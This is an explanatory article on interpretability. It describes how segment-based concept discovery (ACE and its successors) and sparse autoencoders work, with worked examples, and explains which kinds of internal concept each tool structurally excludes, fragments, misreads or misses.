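# Internal concepts that segment-based and dictionary-based discovery cannot surface

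## Internal concepts and the tools that search for them

Concept discovery is the search for the concepts that a trained neural network uses, without a list of concepts to look for. It is part of interpretability, the effort to understand what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Developers design the training procedure but do not choose what the network learns from it, so a model can come to rely on a background colour, a demographic cue or a hidden trigger that nobody thought to test for. Auditors like discovery tools because they can find such features without being told to look for them. But each tool has a fixed form of output, such as a cluster of image pieces or a list of directions, and a network may hold concepts that do not fit that form. If a tool finds nothing suspicious, the auditor still has to work out whether the network is free of problems or the tool could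 not have shown them.

### Activations, layers and positions

A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots and many vision models, first split text into tokens (words or parts of words) or an image into a grid of square patches. Each token or patch is called a position and has its own activation at every layer. A sentence of twenty tokens in a model with thirty layers produces six hundred activations, and each may be thousands of numbers long.

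Each transformer layer adds to the activation it receives, so the activation after layer ten is the original input plus everything the first ten layers have contributed. Within a layer, attention moves information from one position to another, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, such as a dog, the colour red or words of praise. In practice the word covers any property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents and may use, whether or not any human language has a name for it. Researchers who looked for concepts in single neurons, meaning single entries in the activation, found that individual neurons often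 respond to several unrelated things.

### Concepts as directions that add up

Most current tools rest instead on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to a 2013 finding about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words: "king" minus "queen" came out roughly equal to "man" minus "woman". If that pattern is general, one fixed vector leads from the male word to the female word in every such pair. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the hypothesis a compact form. An activation h that encodes the concepts C₁ to Cₙ is a plain sum,

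h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where cᵢ is the vector for concept Cᵢ. In a slightly richer version each vector also has a strength that varies with the input, so that mild and heavy sarcasm lie at different distances along the same direction.

The superposition hypothesis adds the assumption that a network may use far more directions than its activation has numbers. This is possible if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, because a space of thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of such directions. The hypothesis would also explain why some neurons respond to unrelated concepts, since each neuron would take part in representing many of them.

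It is unclear how far the linear hypothesis holds. The strong version covers all concepts, while the weak version covers only some. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong version, including circular representations of the days of the week and spiral representations of numbers in addition problems. They argue that the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always say that a failed case is not one of the concepts it covers. They would prefer researchers to ask about one concept in one model, at one layer, on one dataset.

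"Linear" also has several meanings. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three: a simple classifier can separate the cases, the concept has a consistent direction, or the vectors of simple concepts add up to the vector of the composite. A concept can be separable without having a consistent direction. The difference affects which tool to choose, because a linear classifier needs only separability, but a tool that rebuilds activations as sums depends on the vectors adding up.

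### Two families of discovery tool

Segment-based discovery cuts images into pieces (superpixels), runs each piece through the network and clusters pieces with similar activations. Each cluster, such as one of tyres or police logos, counts as one concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a widely cited version that also scores how much each cluster matters to the network's prediction.

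Dictionary-based discovery takes the sum in the linear hypothesis literally and tries to undo it. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a large stock of directions while using only a few of them at a time. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

Here x is the activation, and z is a longer list with one number for each direction in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so every entry of z is either positive or off. The columns of D are the directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. (Many versions add a constant vector to x̂.) A dictionary feature is one column of D together with its entry in z. Training adjusts W, b and D to make this loss small, on average, over a large sample of activations:

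loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalises bad reconstruction. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, so the λ term penalises activity, and a larger λ makes the features sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. The columns of D usually have a fixed length of one. Barez and colleagues explain that training could otherwise shrink z and scale up D to match, which would lower the penalty without making z sparser.

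In a toy example, each activation consists of two numbers, and the network uses three directions: (1, 0) for fur, (−0.6, 0.8) for snow and (−0.6, −0.8) for lettering. These directions are the columns of D and the rows of W, b is zero, and λ is 0.1.

- An image with fur at strength 2 gives x = (2, 0). Then Wx = (2, −1.2, −1.2), ReLU leaves z = (2, 0, 0), and x̂ = (2, 0). The reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.
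- Snow alone at strength 1 gives x = (−0.6, 0.8), Wx = (−0.6, 1, −0.28) and z = (0, 1, 0), which is again exact. Lettering alone works the same way.
- Fur at strength 2 together with snow at strength 1 gives x = (1.4, 0.8). Now Wx = (1.4, −0.2, −1.48), so z = (1.4, 0, 0) and x̂ = (1.4, 0). The loss is 0.64 + 0.14 = 0.78, and the snow has vanished from the output.

Two numbers can represent three concepts if only one concept is active at a time. Real activations have far more dimensions, so more concepts can be active at once. Top-k SAEs, a common variant, fix the number of active features in advance, and researchers typically set it between 32 and 150.

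The training does not specify concepts such as fur or snow, and researchers name the features afterwards. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the basic procedure in *Position*: a researcher shows a language model some texts on which a feature is high and others on which it is low, and asks what the high ones share. Researchers at Anthropic found a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of the company's Claude models, and turning it up made the chatbot mention the bridge in its answers.

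### Probes, which need a label first

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label that the researcher has chosen. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wx + b), where x is the activation and g turns the scores into probabilities. To probe for fur, a researcher collects images with and without fur, records the activations, fits W and b on some of them and measures accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is in the activation, but not that the network uses it. Low accuracy shows even less, because the probe may be too weak for the form in which the network stores the concept. For example, a quadratic probe, which multiplies activation values together, can make comparisons that a linear one cannot.

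The choice of labels can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and others on a model trained on Othello game records. Linear probes that classified discs as black or white were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. Changing the labels to "mine" and "yours" raised accuracy to 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers, because the activations represented the board from the point of view of the player to move.

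Peng and colleagues distinguish probes, which take a concept as input, from SAEs, which produce concepts as output. Ghorbani and colleagues had earlier made a similar criticism of methods that need hand-labelled examples, because the possible concepts are unlimited and people may fail to pick the right ones. An auditor cannot label examples of a flaw that nobody has thought of. Discovery tools do not need such labels, but their design, rather than the auditor's imagination, then limits what they can find.

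### Four kinds of concept that cause trouble

*Relational concepts* concern how things relate to one another. A red cup on a blue plate and a blue cup on a red plate involve the same colours and objects, and differ only in which colour goes with which object. That information is called binding. Adding the vectors for red, cup, blue and plate loses it, because the sum is the same for both scenes. A network could keep a separate direction for every combination, but ten colours and a hundred objects would already need a thousand directions. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) study a simple relation of this kind, whether two patches of an image belong to the same object. They reason that any grouping into objects must arise between patches, because the patch is the smallest unit such a model has.

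In *absent or opposite concepts*, the informative feature is missing or reversed. People tell a bicycle from a motorbike partly by its lack of an engine. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept when the concept's presence lowers the unit's activation. In their example, an image classifier can become more confident that a dog is an Irish setter because other breeds' snouts are absent. Opposites such as hot and cold raise a related problem if the network places them at the two ends of one direction.

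*Concepts spread over many features* are typically continuous. Outdoor temperature, for example, passes from freezing through mild to hot without a natural break. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, weekdays and colours, and found smooth curved shapes, which they call manifolds. When they moved activations gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" cases to the centre of the "Thursday" cases, the model's output also shifted smoothly, so the shape affects the model's behaviour. Each feature in a dictionary is a straight direction, so it may take many features to cover one curve.

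*Concepts spread over positions or layers* do not appear in full in any single activation. For example, "Lovely weather" is sarcastic in a letter about a flood, but no single word of the letter contains the sarcasm. Barez and colleagues use refusal, when a chatbot declines to answer, as an example of a concept that may be spread over layers. A direction at one layer can switch refusal on or off, but it may be only part of a representation that spans several layers and components.

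### Four ways a tool can fail

A concept is *excluded by construction* if no output the tool can produce would express it. ACE outputs groups of image pieces, which cannot express a relation such as "the cup is to the left of the plate." A feature of a standard SAE responds to one activation, from one position at one layer, so it cannot express "these two patches belong together" when that depends on activations at two positions. Whether a concept is excluded therefore depends on how the network stores it. If an earlier layer has already compared the patches and written the result into one patch's activation, a dictionary feature could pick it up. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues more generally that each SAE design assumes something about how concepts lie in activation space, so changing the design can reveal some concepts and hide others.

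A concept is *fragmented* if its information survives in the output but is split into pieces, none of which represents the concept by itself. Temperature might come out as one feature for frost, another for cool evenings and several overlapping ones for heat. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a dictionary that reconstructs well must have preserved the concept's shape somewhere in its features, but an auditor who reads the features one at a time will not see it.

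A concept is *misread* if the tool finds a feature for it but the usual labelling hides what the feature means. Encoded absences are prone to this because people label a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and the concept that suppresses the unit is missing from those inputs. Hesse and colleagues therefore also look at the inputs for which the unit's activation is lowest.

Finally, a concept can be *missed in practice*, meaning that the tool could express it but does not find it. This is often because the concept is rare. In a simple model from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), where every concept is either on or off, the best dictionary with N features contains the N most frequent concepts. Chance also affects which concepts the tool finds. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained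 on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, and the rare features vary most.

These failures have different remedies. More data or a larger dictionary can bring in a concept that the tool missed in practice. Better labelling fixes a misreading without retraining. Fragments have to be put back together. Bhalla and colleagues try to do this by grouping features according to whether they tend to fire together or separately, though they call this unreliable where features respond to a mixture of things.

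Simply making a dictionary larger may not fix fragmentation, and it can even make rare concepts harder to find. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where the dictionary had 100 million features, the most common concept was a manifold, and every other concept was simply on or off. If slicing the manifold more finely kept helping for long enough, the dictionary used nearly all its features on the manifold and found only 3 million concepts. They do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. On some artificial shapes, finer slicing stopped helping early, which would prevent the problem.

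Exclusion is the only one of these failures that more data, a larger dictionary or relabelling cannot fix. The tool will not report the concept whether or not the network has it, so the auditor needs a tool with a different form of output.

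## What the segment-based procedure excludes at each step

ACE explains one class of one image classifier at a time. It works in a fixed series of steps, and each step discards something that later steps cannot recover. Ghorbani and colleagues tested it on Inception-V3, a convolutional network (an older design that scans images with small filters) that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They ran ACE on 100 of those classes, chosen at random.

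### Cutting the images up

For each class, ACE takes 50 images and divides them into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, so that the small ones can capture textures and the large ones can capture parts and objects. This produces 145 superpixels per image and 7,250 per class.

Once the image is cut into pieces, a concept has to be something that a piece can contain. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers concepts "present in the form of groups of pixels" and that more abstract ones may be hard to extract automatically. Even at the coarsest setting, the average piece covers only a fifteenth of the image, so no piece shows how many people are in a photograph or whether its layout is symmetrical. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of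 a classifier that recognises doctors. The classifier may rely on whether the person is a woman, and it may encode that concept across the whole image. Some global properties survive the cutting. A yellow tint shows in every piece, but the clusters would probably form around what the pieces depict rather than the tint.

### Passing each piece through the network alone

ACE then enlarges each piece to the network's input size, fills the space around it with grey, and records the activation at a late layer. This removes information about the piece's original location and size. In one published example, two car windows end up in the same cluster although one is twice as large as the other. Discarding size helps group windows together, but it rules out any concept that depends on how big something is relative to its surroundings.

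The segment-based procedure also excludes relations between pieces, and does so more thoroughly than a dictionary, which can pick up a comparison made by an earlier layer. When a cup goes through the network alone, there is no plate in the input, so the network never computes "left of the plate". A relation within a single piece, such as a hubcap within a tyre, can survive, but superpixel boundaries tend to fall where the colour changes, which is often where two parts meet.

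Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) point out in *CRAFT* that the grey filling can introduce artefacts, because the network responds to the whole input, including the grey. Some clusters may therefore reflect the outline of the segments as well as their content.

### Clustering, and discarding what is rare

ACE groups the pieces with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres (here 25) and assigns each piece to the nearest one. It then keeps only the 40 pieces closest to each centre. At most 1,000 of the 7,250 pieces remain, or about 14 percent. Finally it drops whole clusters, unless they meet at least one of these conditions:

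- The pieces come from more than half of the images.
- The pieces come from more than a quarter of the images, and there are more pieces than images.
- There are more than twice as many pieces as images.

This rule is meant to remove clusters that have little to do with the class. If one photograph of a police van contains a lot of grass, for example, the grass pieces will resemble each other and form a cluster. But the rule can also remove concepts an auditor would want to find. Suppose that 5 of the 50 photographs carry a photographer's watermark and that ACE cuts it out cleanly at all three resolutions. The resulting 15 pieces come from only a tenth of the images, so their cluster fails every condition.

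ACE could express the watermark, since it is a group of pixels, so the watermark is missed in practice rather than excluded by construction. The usual remedy of more data does not help, because all the thresholds grow with the number of images. A watermark on a tenth of 5,000 photographs fails them just as it did with 50. The auditor would have to lower the thresholds or gather images in which the watermark is common, and the second option requires already suspecting the watermark.

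### Ranking by TCAV score

ACE ranks the surviving clusters using the score from TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced to test whether a given concept matters to a given class. In the original method, a person supplies example images of the concept. The paper named automatic discovery as future work, and ACE automates this step by using its clusters as the examples.

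TCAV first trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept's examples from those of random images. The vector v at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector. For each image x of the class, TCAV then computes how the class score would change if the activation moved slightly in that direction. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, write this as

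S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the activation and h turns activations into the score for the class. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If that is so for 45 images out of 50, the score is 0.9. Only the sign counts, so a concept that helps slightly in 45 images outranks one that helps a great deal in 30.

A concept that lowers the class score in 45 of the 50 images gets a score of 0.1. This is as strong a finding as a score of 0.9, but ACE returns the highest-scoring concepts, and this one ranks at the bottom. Ghorbani and colleagues also found incoherent clusters there, so a reader could reasonably mistake the concept for one of them. It is misread, in the sense used earlier, and reading the list from the bottom up might recover it.

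The segment-based procedure cannot find a concept that never appears in the class's images. Fifty photographs of bicycles contain no engines, so even if the network relies on their absence, no segment shows an engine and there is no engine concept to rank. The procedure's design can therefore exclude absences that the network encodes.

The ranking can also overrate a concept. Gupta and Narayanan describe a test in which vertical lines were always red and horizontal ones green. A network that had learned only the orientation still received a high TCAV score for colour, because colour and orientation were correlated in the data.

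### What the original tests measured

Ghorbani and colleagues first checked whether the clusters make sense to people. Thirty participants tried to find the odd one out in sets of six images. They were right 99 percent of the time on ACE's concepts and 97 percent on concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants also chose between four pieces of one concept and four random pieces from the same class, and picked the concept as more meaningful 95.6 percent of the time. When they described the concept in one word, an average of 56 percent chose the same word or a synonym. These results show that the concepts ACE returns are coherent. But the tests covered only those concepts, so the results could have been just as good if ACE had missed most of the network's concepts.

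The next test comes closer to measuring completeness. On 1,000 new images, Ghorbani and colleagues added and removed concepts in order of importance. Adding the five most important concepts restored about 80 percent of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80 percent of the images it had classified correctly. This is good evidence that the pieces matter, but the test cannot distinguish the effect of the pieces from the effect of the relations between them. Removing the cup also removes its spatial relation to the plate on its right, so a network that relied on that relation would fail in the same way.

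The stitching test addresses arrangement directly. For each class, they scattered examples of the four most important concepts at random over a blank image and asked the network to classify the result, with 100 such images per class. For 20 classes it got more than 80 percent right, and for more than half of the classes it got above 40 percent, where guessing would succeed once in a thousand tries. Patches of zebra skin were enough for "zebra", and jerseys were enough for "basketball". (The jersey also ranked above the ball in the ordinary ACE results. When the researchers looked at 50 training images of basketball, 48 had a jersey in them.)

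The network does not need the normal arrangement of parts, at least for those 20 classes. If this were true in general, an auditor would miss very little by losing the relations, because there would be few to find.

The test does not establish that much. A network can classify an image as "zebra" from stripes alone and still use the layout of a real photograph, for example to distinguish between two similar animals. In the remaining classes, which are fewer than half, accuracy was 40 percent or lower. The scrambled arrangement might be the cause, but so might the blank background or the absence of a fifth concept. Showing the same four pieces in their natural layout would help distinguish these causes. The large pieces also keep their internal arrangement.

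The task also matters. Ghorbani and colleagues connect their result to earlier findings that convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, and many ImageNet classes have a distinctive texture. The same result would be surprising in a network that checks whether building workers are wearing their helmets or carrying them.

### A dictionary with one active entry

ACE looks very different from a sparse autoencoder, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that both solve versions of the same problem. Put the activations into a matrix A, one per row. Then look for a matrix V whose columns are concept directions, and a matrix U that gives the amount of each concept in each row, so that

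A ≈ UVᵀ

with the smallest possible squared error. This is called dictionary learning. V plays the part of the SAE's D, and each row of U plays the part of z. The methods differ in the restrictions that they put on the two matrices:

- In k-means, which ACE uses, each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros.
- In principal component analysis (PCA), the directions in V are at right angles to one another.
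- In non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), neither U nor V contains a negative number.
- In a sparse autoencoder, a neural network computes U from A, and only a limited number of entries per row may differ from zero.

ACE is therefore a dictionary in which every piece has exactly one active entry, always at strength 1. If stripes have the direction (1, 0) and red has the direction (0, 1), a piece with red stripes has the activation (1, 1). NMF can represent it as one part stripes and one part red. With centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1), k-means assigns the piece to one centre and drops the other concept. A third centre at (1, 1) would fit the piece exactly, but it would make "red stripes" a separate concept with no connection to either red or stripes. Covering every combination of ten colours and ten textures this way would take a hundred centres, while NMF could use twenty directions. ACE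 has 25 centres for everything in the class.

The restriction shows in k-means's higher reconstruction error. On ResNet50, another convolutional network, Fel, Boutin and colleagues found a relative error of 0.66 for k-means, 0.57 for NMF and 0.54 for PCA. But k-means's concepts were the most stable when they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, and PCA's were the least stable.

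The common formula also separates ACE's restriction on U and V from its choice of what goes into the rows of A. Replacing k-means with NMF would let a piece contain several concepts, but it would not restore the context that the piece lost when ACE cut it out.

### Successors that change the rows or the restrictions

ICE, introduced in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), changes both. It runs whole images through the network, takes one row of A from each location in the last feature map (the grid of activations that a convolutional layer produces), and then applies NMF. Each row is computed with the surrounding image in place, so it can include context. If the network has compared the cup with the plate and stored the result at the cup's location, ICE could in principle find a direction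 for it. ICE still excludes a relation that exists only in the combination of two rows, because the factorisation describes each row separately.

ICE also partly addresses concepts that count against a class. When it is applied to the last layer before the final linear step, each concept's weight follows directly from the network's own weights, so a concept that is present in the images but lowers the class score gets a negative weight.

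ICE can turn its concepts back into activations, so Zhang and colleagues measured how much the explanation loses by running the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network and comparing the predictions with the originals. PCA did best, with NMF close behind, and clustering did worst. But people found PCA's concepts hard to use. In a study, 157 participants matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, their accuracy was 74 percent for NMF, 66 percent for clustering and 38 percent for PCA. NMF scored higher than clustering in all three set-ups, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. All three methods worked on the same whole images, so the study compares the methods' restrictions but does not measure how much harm cutting images into segments does.

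CRAFT, from Fel, Picard and colleagues, returns to using pieces of images, but the pieces are rectangular crops. Networks are often trained on crops, so these need no grey filling. A crop keeps an object's immediate surroundings and loses the rest of the image. CRAFT also selects images by the class the network predicts rather than their true class, so it includes images the network misclassifies. In one example, the network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and CRAFT traced the error to "dirt" and "ski pants", which are common in pictures of people shovelling snow.

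Two further changes in CRAFT affect what it can find. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the tenth of the crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises them again at an earlier layer, where the network may not have merged the concept's components yet. CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with the total Sobol index. To compute the index, it varies the strengths of all concepts at random and estimates the share of the variation in the output that would remain, on average, if every concept except one were held fixed. The index ignores the direction of the effect, so a concept that is present and lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it.

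It also detects concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose the class score is the product of two concept strengths, each varying uniformly between 0 and 1. Each concept alone accounts for 3/7 of the variation, but its total index is 4/7 because it includes the 1/7 that comes from their interaction. This comes closer to capturing a relation than anything in ACE does, but a single number per concept does not show which other concept it interacts with or which of the two was on the left.

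Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do, on a scale where people who receive no explanation score 1. CRAFT scored 1.53 and ACE 1.15 on telling huskies from wolves, and they scored 1.15 and 1.05 on a set of leaf images. Both scored below 1 on two species of fox, meaning that people predicted the classifier less well with the concepts than with no explanation.

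FACE keeps NMF and changes what counts as a good fit. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, argue that a small reconstruction error can hide a large change in the prediction, because NMF favours directions in which the activations vary a lot and the classifier may depend on one in which they vary little. They therefore minimise

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

Here W is the dictionary, h is the part of the network that makes the prediction, and KL measures how much the predictions from the rebuilt activations differ from the original predictions. On pictures of trains that the network had classified correctly, the prediction stayed correct for only 40 percent of CRAFT's reconstructions, compared with all of FACE's.

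This helps with faint but important concepts, which the earlier methods could express but tended to miss. The form of the output is unchanged, and FACE still works class by class and only on convolutional networks. Bhusal and colleagues also ran ACE on ImageNet. When they restored concepts in order of importance, ACE scored 0.69, against 0.91 for ICE, 0.93 for CRAFT and 0.97 for FACE. When they deleted concepts, ACE (0.51) came out slightly ahead of ICE (0.48), so the newer methods do not score better on every measure. The newer methods also give different results from one another, although all three use NMF. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT pointed to the hair, ICE to the forehead and FACE to facial features.

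### Better segmenters

Other recent methods still divide images into segments but draw them better. Segmentation models can now outline a whole object or part, where superpixels often capture only a fragment. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes Explain Any Concept, which combines the segmenter SAM with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the segments. Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) finds every instance of a concept in an image, given a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" or an example picture.

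*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) carries the outline of a segment through every layer of a convolutional network and keeps only the activations inside it, so it doesn't need grey filling. For transformers, it runs the whole image and averages the activations of the patches that the segment covers, so these activations retain context. But the search starts from a list of text attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", which a segmenter then looks for. ConEx keeps the attributes that occur often enough and that together cover the object well. A concept without a name never enters the list, and a background that gives away the class seems likely to fail the coverage test. ConEx produces cleaner segments than ACE, but ACE could return concepts that nobody had thought to describe.

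Better segmenters still only outline regions, so they don't help surface relations. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) moves further away from relations by training a classifier to work on separate masked segments, and its explanations list only the segments that contributed positively. Methods that express relations or absences have a different kind of output. Gupta and Narayanan describe one that builds a graph whose nodes are object parts and whose edges record which parts occur together and how they are arranged in space. Another produces explanations of the form "the image has A and B and does not have C".

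*CFM* (2026) passes the whole image through a vision model instead of cutting it into segments, then applies a sparse autoencoder to each patch's activation. A patch can therefore have several active concepts, and its activation can include information from the rest of the image. In each patch, a concept's contribution to a label is its strength there multiplied by the similarity between its direction and the label's text embedding (the vector that represents the label's wording). These contributions are added across patches, so a relation between two patches has no separate contribution unless the vision model has already encoded it in the activation of one of them.

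## What the mathematics of sparse autoencoders assumes about concepts

Running a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a whole image avoids the losses from cutting the image up. But the encoder has its own restrictions, mostly from the step that determines which features are active (ReLU in the standard design).

### The encoder as a projection

The encoder computes one score per feature, v = Wx + b, and then turns the scores into the code z. Hindupur and colleagues describe the second step as a projection, which replaces v with the nearest point in a set S of allowed codes. For ReLU, S contains every vector without negative entries. The nearest such vector to (2, −1.2, −1.2) is (2, 0, 0), which is what ReLU returns. For TopK, S contains the vectors that have no negative entries and at most k non-zero ones. JumpReLU, a variant in which a feature turns on only above a learned threshold,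 combines ReLU with a second projection onto vectors of zeros and ones.

The choice of S determines the shape of the region of activation space where a feature can be on. Hindupur and colleagues call this region the feature's receptive field, a term from neuroscience. A feature can stand for one concept only if its receptive field contains that concept's activations and no others, so every encoder comes with an assumption about how concepts are laid out.

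- With ReLU and JumpReLU, a feature is on wherever its score exceeds a fixed value. That region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The encoder therefore assumes linear separability: a flat boundary can divide each concept from all the others.
- With TopK, a feature is on wherever its score is among the k highest. If there are no biases, doubling x doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the direction of x matters. The receptive fields are made up of pyramids with their tips at the origin, and the encoder assumes that concepts differ in angle. Because TopK gives every input the same number of features, it also assumes that every concept varies in the same number of dimensions.

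All three encoders also rule out negative strengths, so a dictionary needs separate features for hot and cold even if the network puts them at opposite ends of one direction.

### Three concepts on one ray

Suppose a network stores mild, moderate and severe cases of something at distances 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction u. The activations are u, 2u and 3u. A ReLU feature with weights w and bias b has the score

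s(t) = t(w·u) + b

at distance t. This is a straight line in t, so s(2) is the average of s(1) and s(3). If the feature is off for the mild and severe cases, s(1) and s(3) are both zero or less. Their average is then zero or less too, and the feature is off for the moderate case. No half-space contains only the middle concept. A larger dictionary does not help, because the argument applies to each feature separately. For JumpReLU, the same proof works with the threshold in place of zero.

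TopK fails for a different reason. The scores at 2u and 3u are two and three times the scores at u, so the ranking is the same and the same features are on for all three concepts. (Many implementations first subtract a learned vector from x. The argument then holds for rays that start at that vector.)

The proof rules out a single feature for the moderate cases, but the code can still contain the information. A ReLU dictionary could fragment the concept across two features, one that turns on at distance 1.5 and another that turns on at 2.5, so that "moderate" would mean the first is on and the second is off. Or one feature along u could have strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and an auditor who looked only at its strongest examples would misread it as "severe". Arrangements like this may well occur in practice, since Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work on networks in which the length of a vector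 carries information.

### SpaDE and what it recovers

To show that a different encoder can find such concepts, Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder). It gives each feature a prototype, which is a point wᵢ in activation space, and scores the feature by how close x is to that point:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Sparsemax projects its input onto the set of codes whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. The number λ controls how quickly a feature fades with distance.

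With prototypes at u, 2u and 3u and λ = 1, the moderate case has squared distances of 1, 0 and 1, so its scores are −1, 0 and −1. The nearest allowed code is (0, 1, 0), which means the middle concept now has its own feature. An activation at 1.5u gives the code (0.5, 0.5, 0).

Hindupur and colleagues compared SpaDE with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK in four experiments. They scored features by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a feature's firings that occur on examples of the concept with the share of the concept's examples that make the feature fire.

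The first experiment tested separability with six clusters of points placed around a centre at 60-degree intervals, alternately at distances 1 and 3. The three outer clusters form a triangle around the inner ones, so no straight line can separate an inner cluster from all the others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did rather poorly on both, even though the clusters differ in angle. SpaDE scored 1 on both. Reconstruction error did not reveal these differences. TopK's error fell furthest when many features could be active, because it used two features as coordinate axes for all the data. These axes can fit every point without identifying any cluster.

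The second experiment tested the assumption about dimensions. It used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so k = 32, a common setting, was too small for the last two. The other encoders used more features for clusters with more dimensions, and at one setting the number of features SpaDE used matched the true dimensions almost exactly.

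The other two experiments used activations from trained networks. In a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best features identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. For DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, the researchers trained dictionaries of 200 features on the model's activations for ten classes of photographs. SpaDE had the best features for every class, with perfect scores for tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump.

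SpaDE's success on the artificial clusters is unsurprising, because its designers built it to handle the two properties those clusters isolate. Its results on trained networks are better evidence, since nobody arranged those networks' activations to suit the method. But all four experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, such as nouns and verbs, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping concepts may behave differently.

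For example, suppose fur and snow have perpendicular directions, and an image contains fur at strength 3 and snow at strength 1, so that x = (3, 1). A ReLU dictionary with those two directions recovers both strengths. A SpaDE dictionary with prototypes at (3, 0) and (0, 3) and λ = 1 finds squared distances of 1 and 13 and returns (1, 0), which omits the snow. Snow reappears if λ is below about 0.08, but then all three features on the ray are on for the moderate case. A prototype at (3, 1) would also work, but needing a separate prototype for every combination is the same problem that k-means has with red stripes. SpaDE can therefore pick out the middle of the ray, but it can miss a faint concept next to a strong one.

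### Features that share dimensions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can miss concepts even if the linear hypothesis is exactly true. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the linear and superposition hypotheses hold and that the concepts' strengths are independent of one another. It uses a simplified SAE with no bias or sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of the encoder's matrix.

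Let the columns of P be the network's concept vectors, so that concepts with strengths c produce the activation Pc. Cui and colleagues derive a closed-form solution, a formula for the best encoder. It says that if the vectors that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the SAE reconstructs best when its encoder is Pᵀ. The code is then

z = ReLU(PᵀPc)

If all the concept vectors were perpendicular, PᵀP would be the identity and z would equal c. When vectors point in partly opposite directions, each active concept reduces the others' strengths.

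In the first worked example, three concepts have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third nearly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE then gives the three concepts strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the first appear strongest although it was the weakest.

The input with strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produces exactly the same activation as the other input, so no tool that reads only this activation, whether an SAE or anything else, could tell the two apart. Later layers of the network couldn't either, unless the missing information is preserved at another position.

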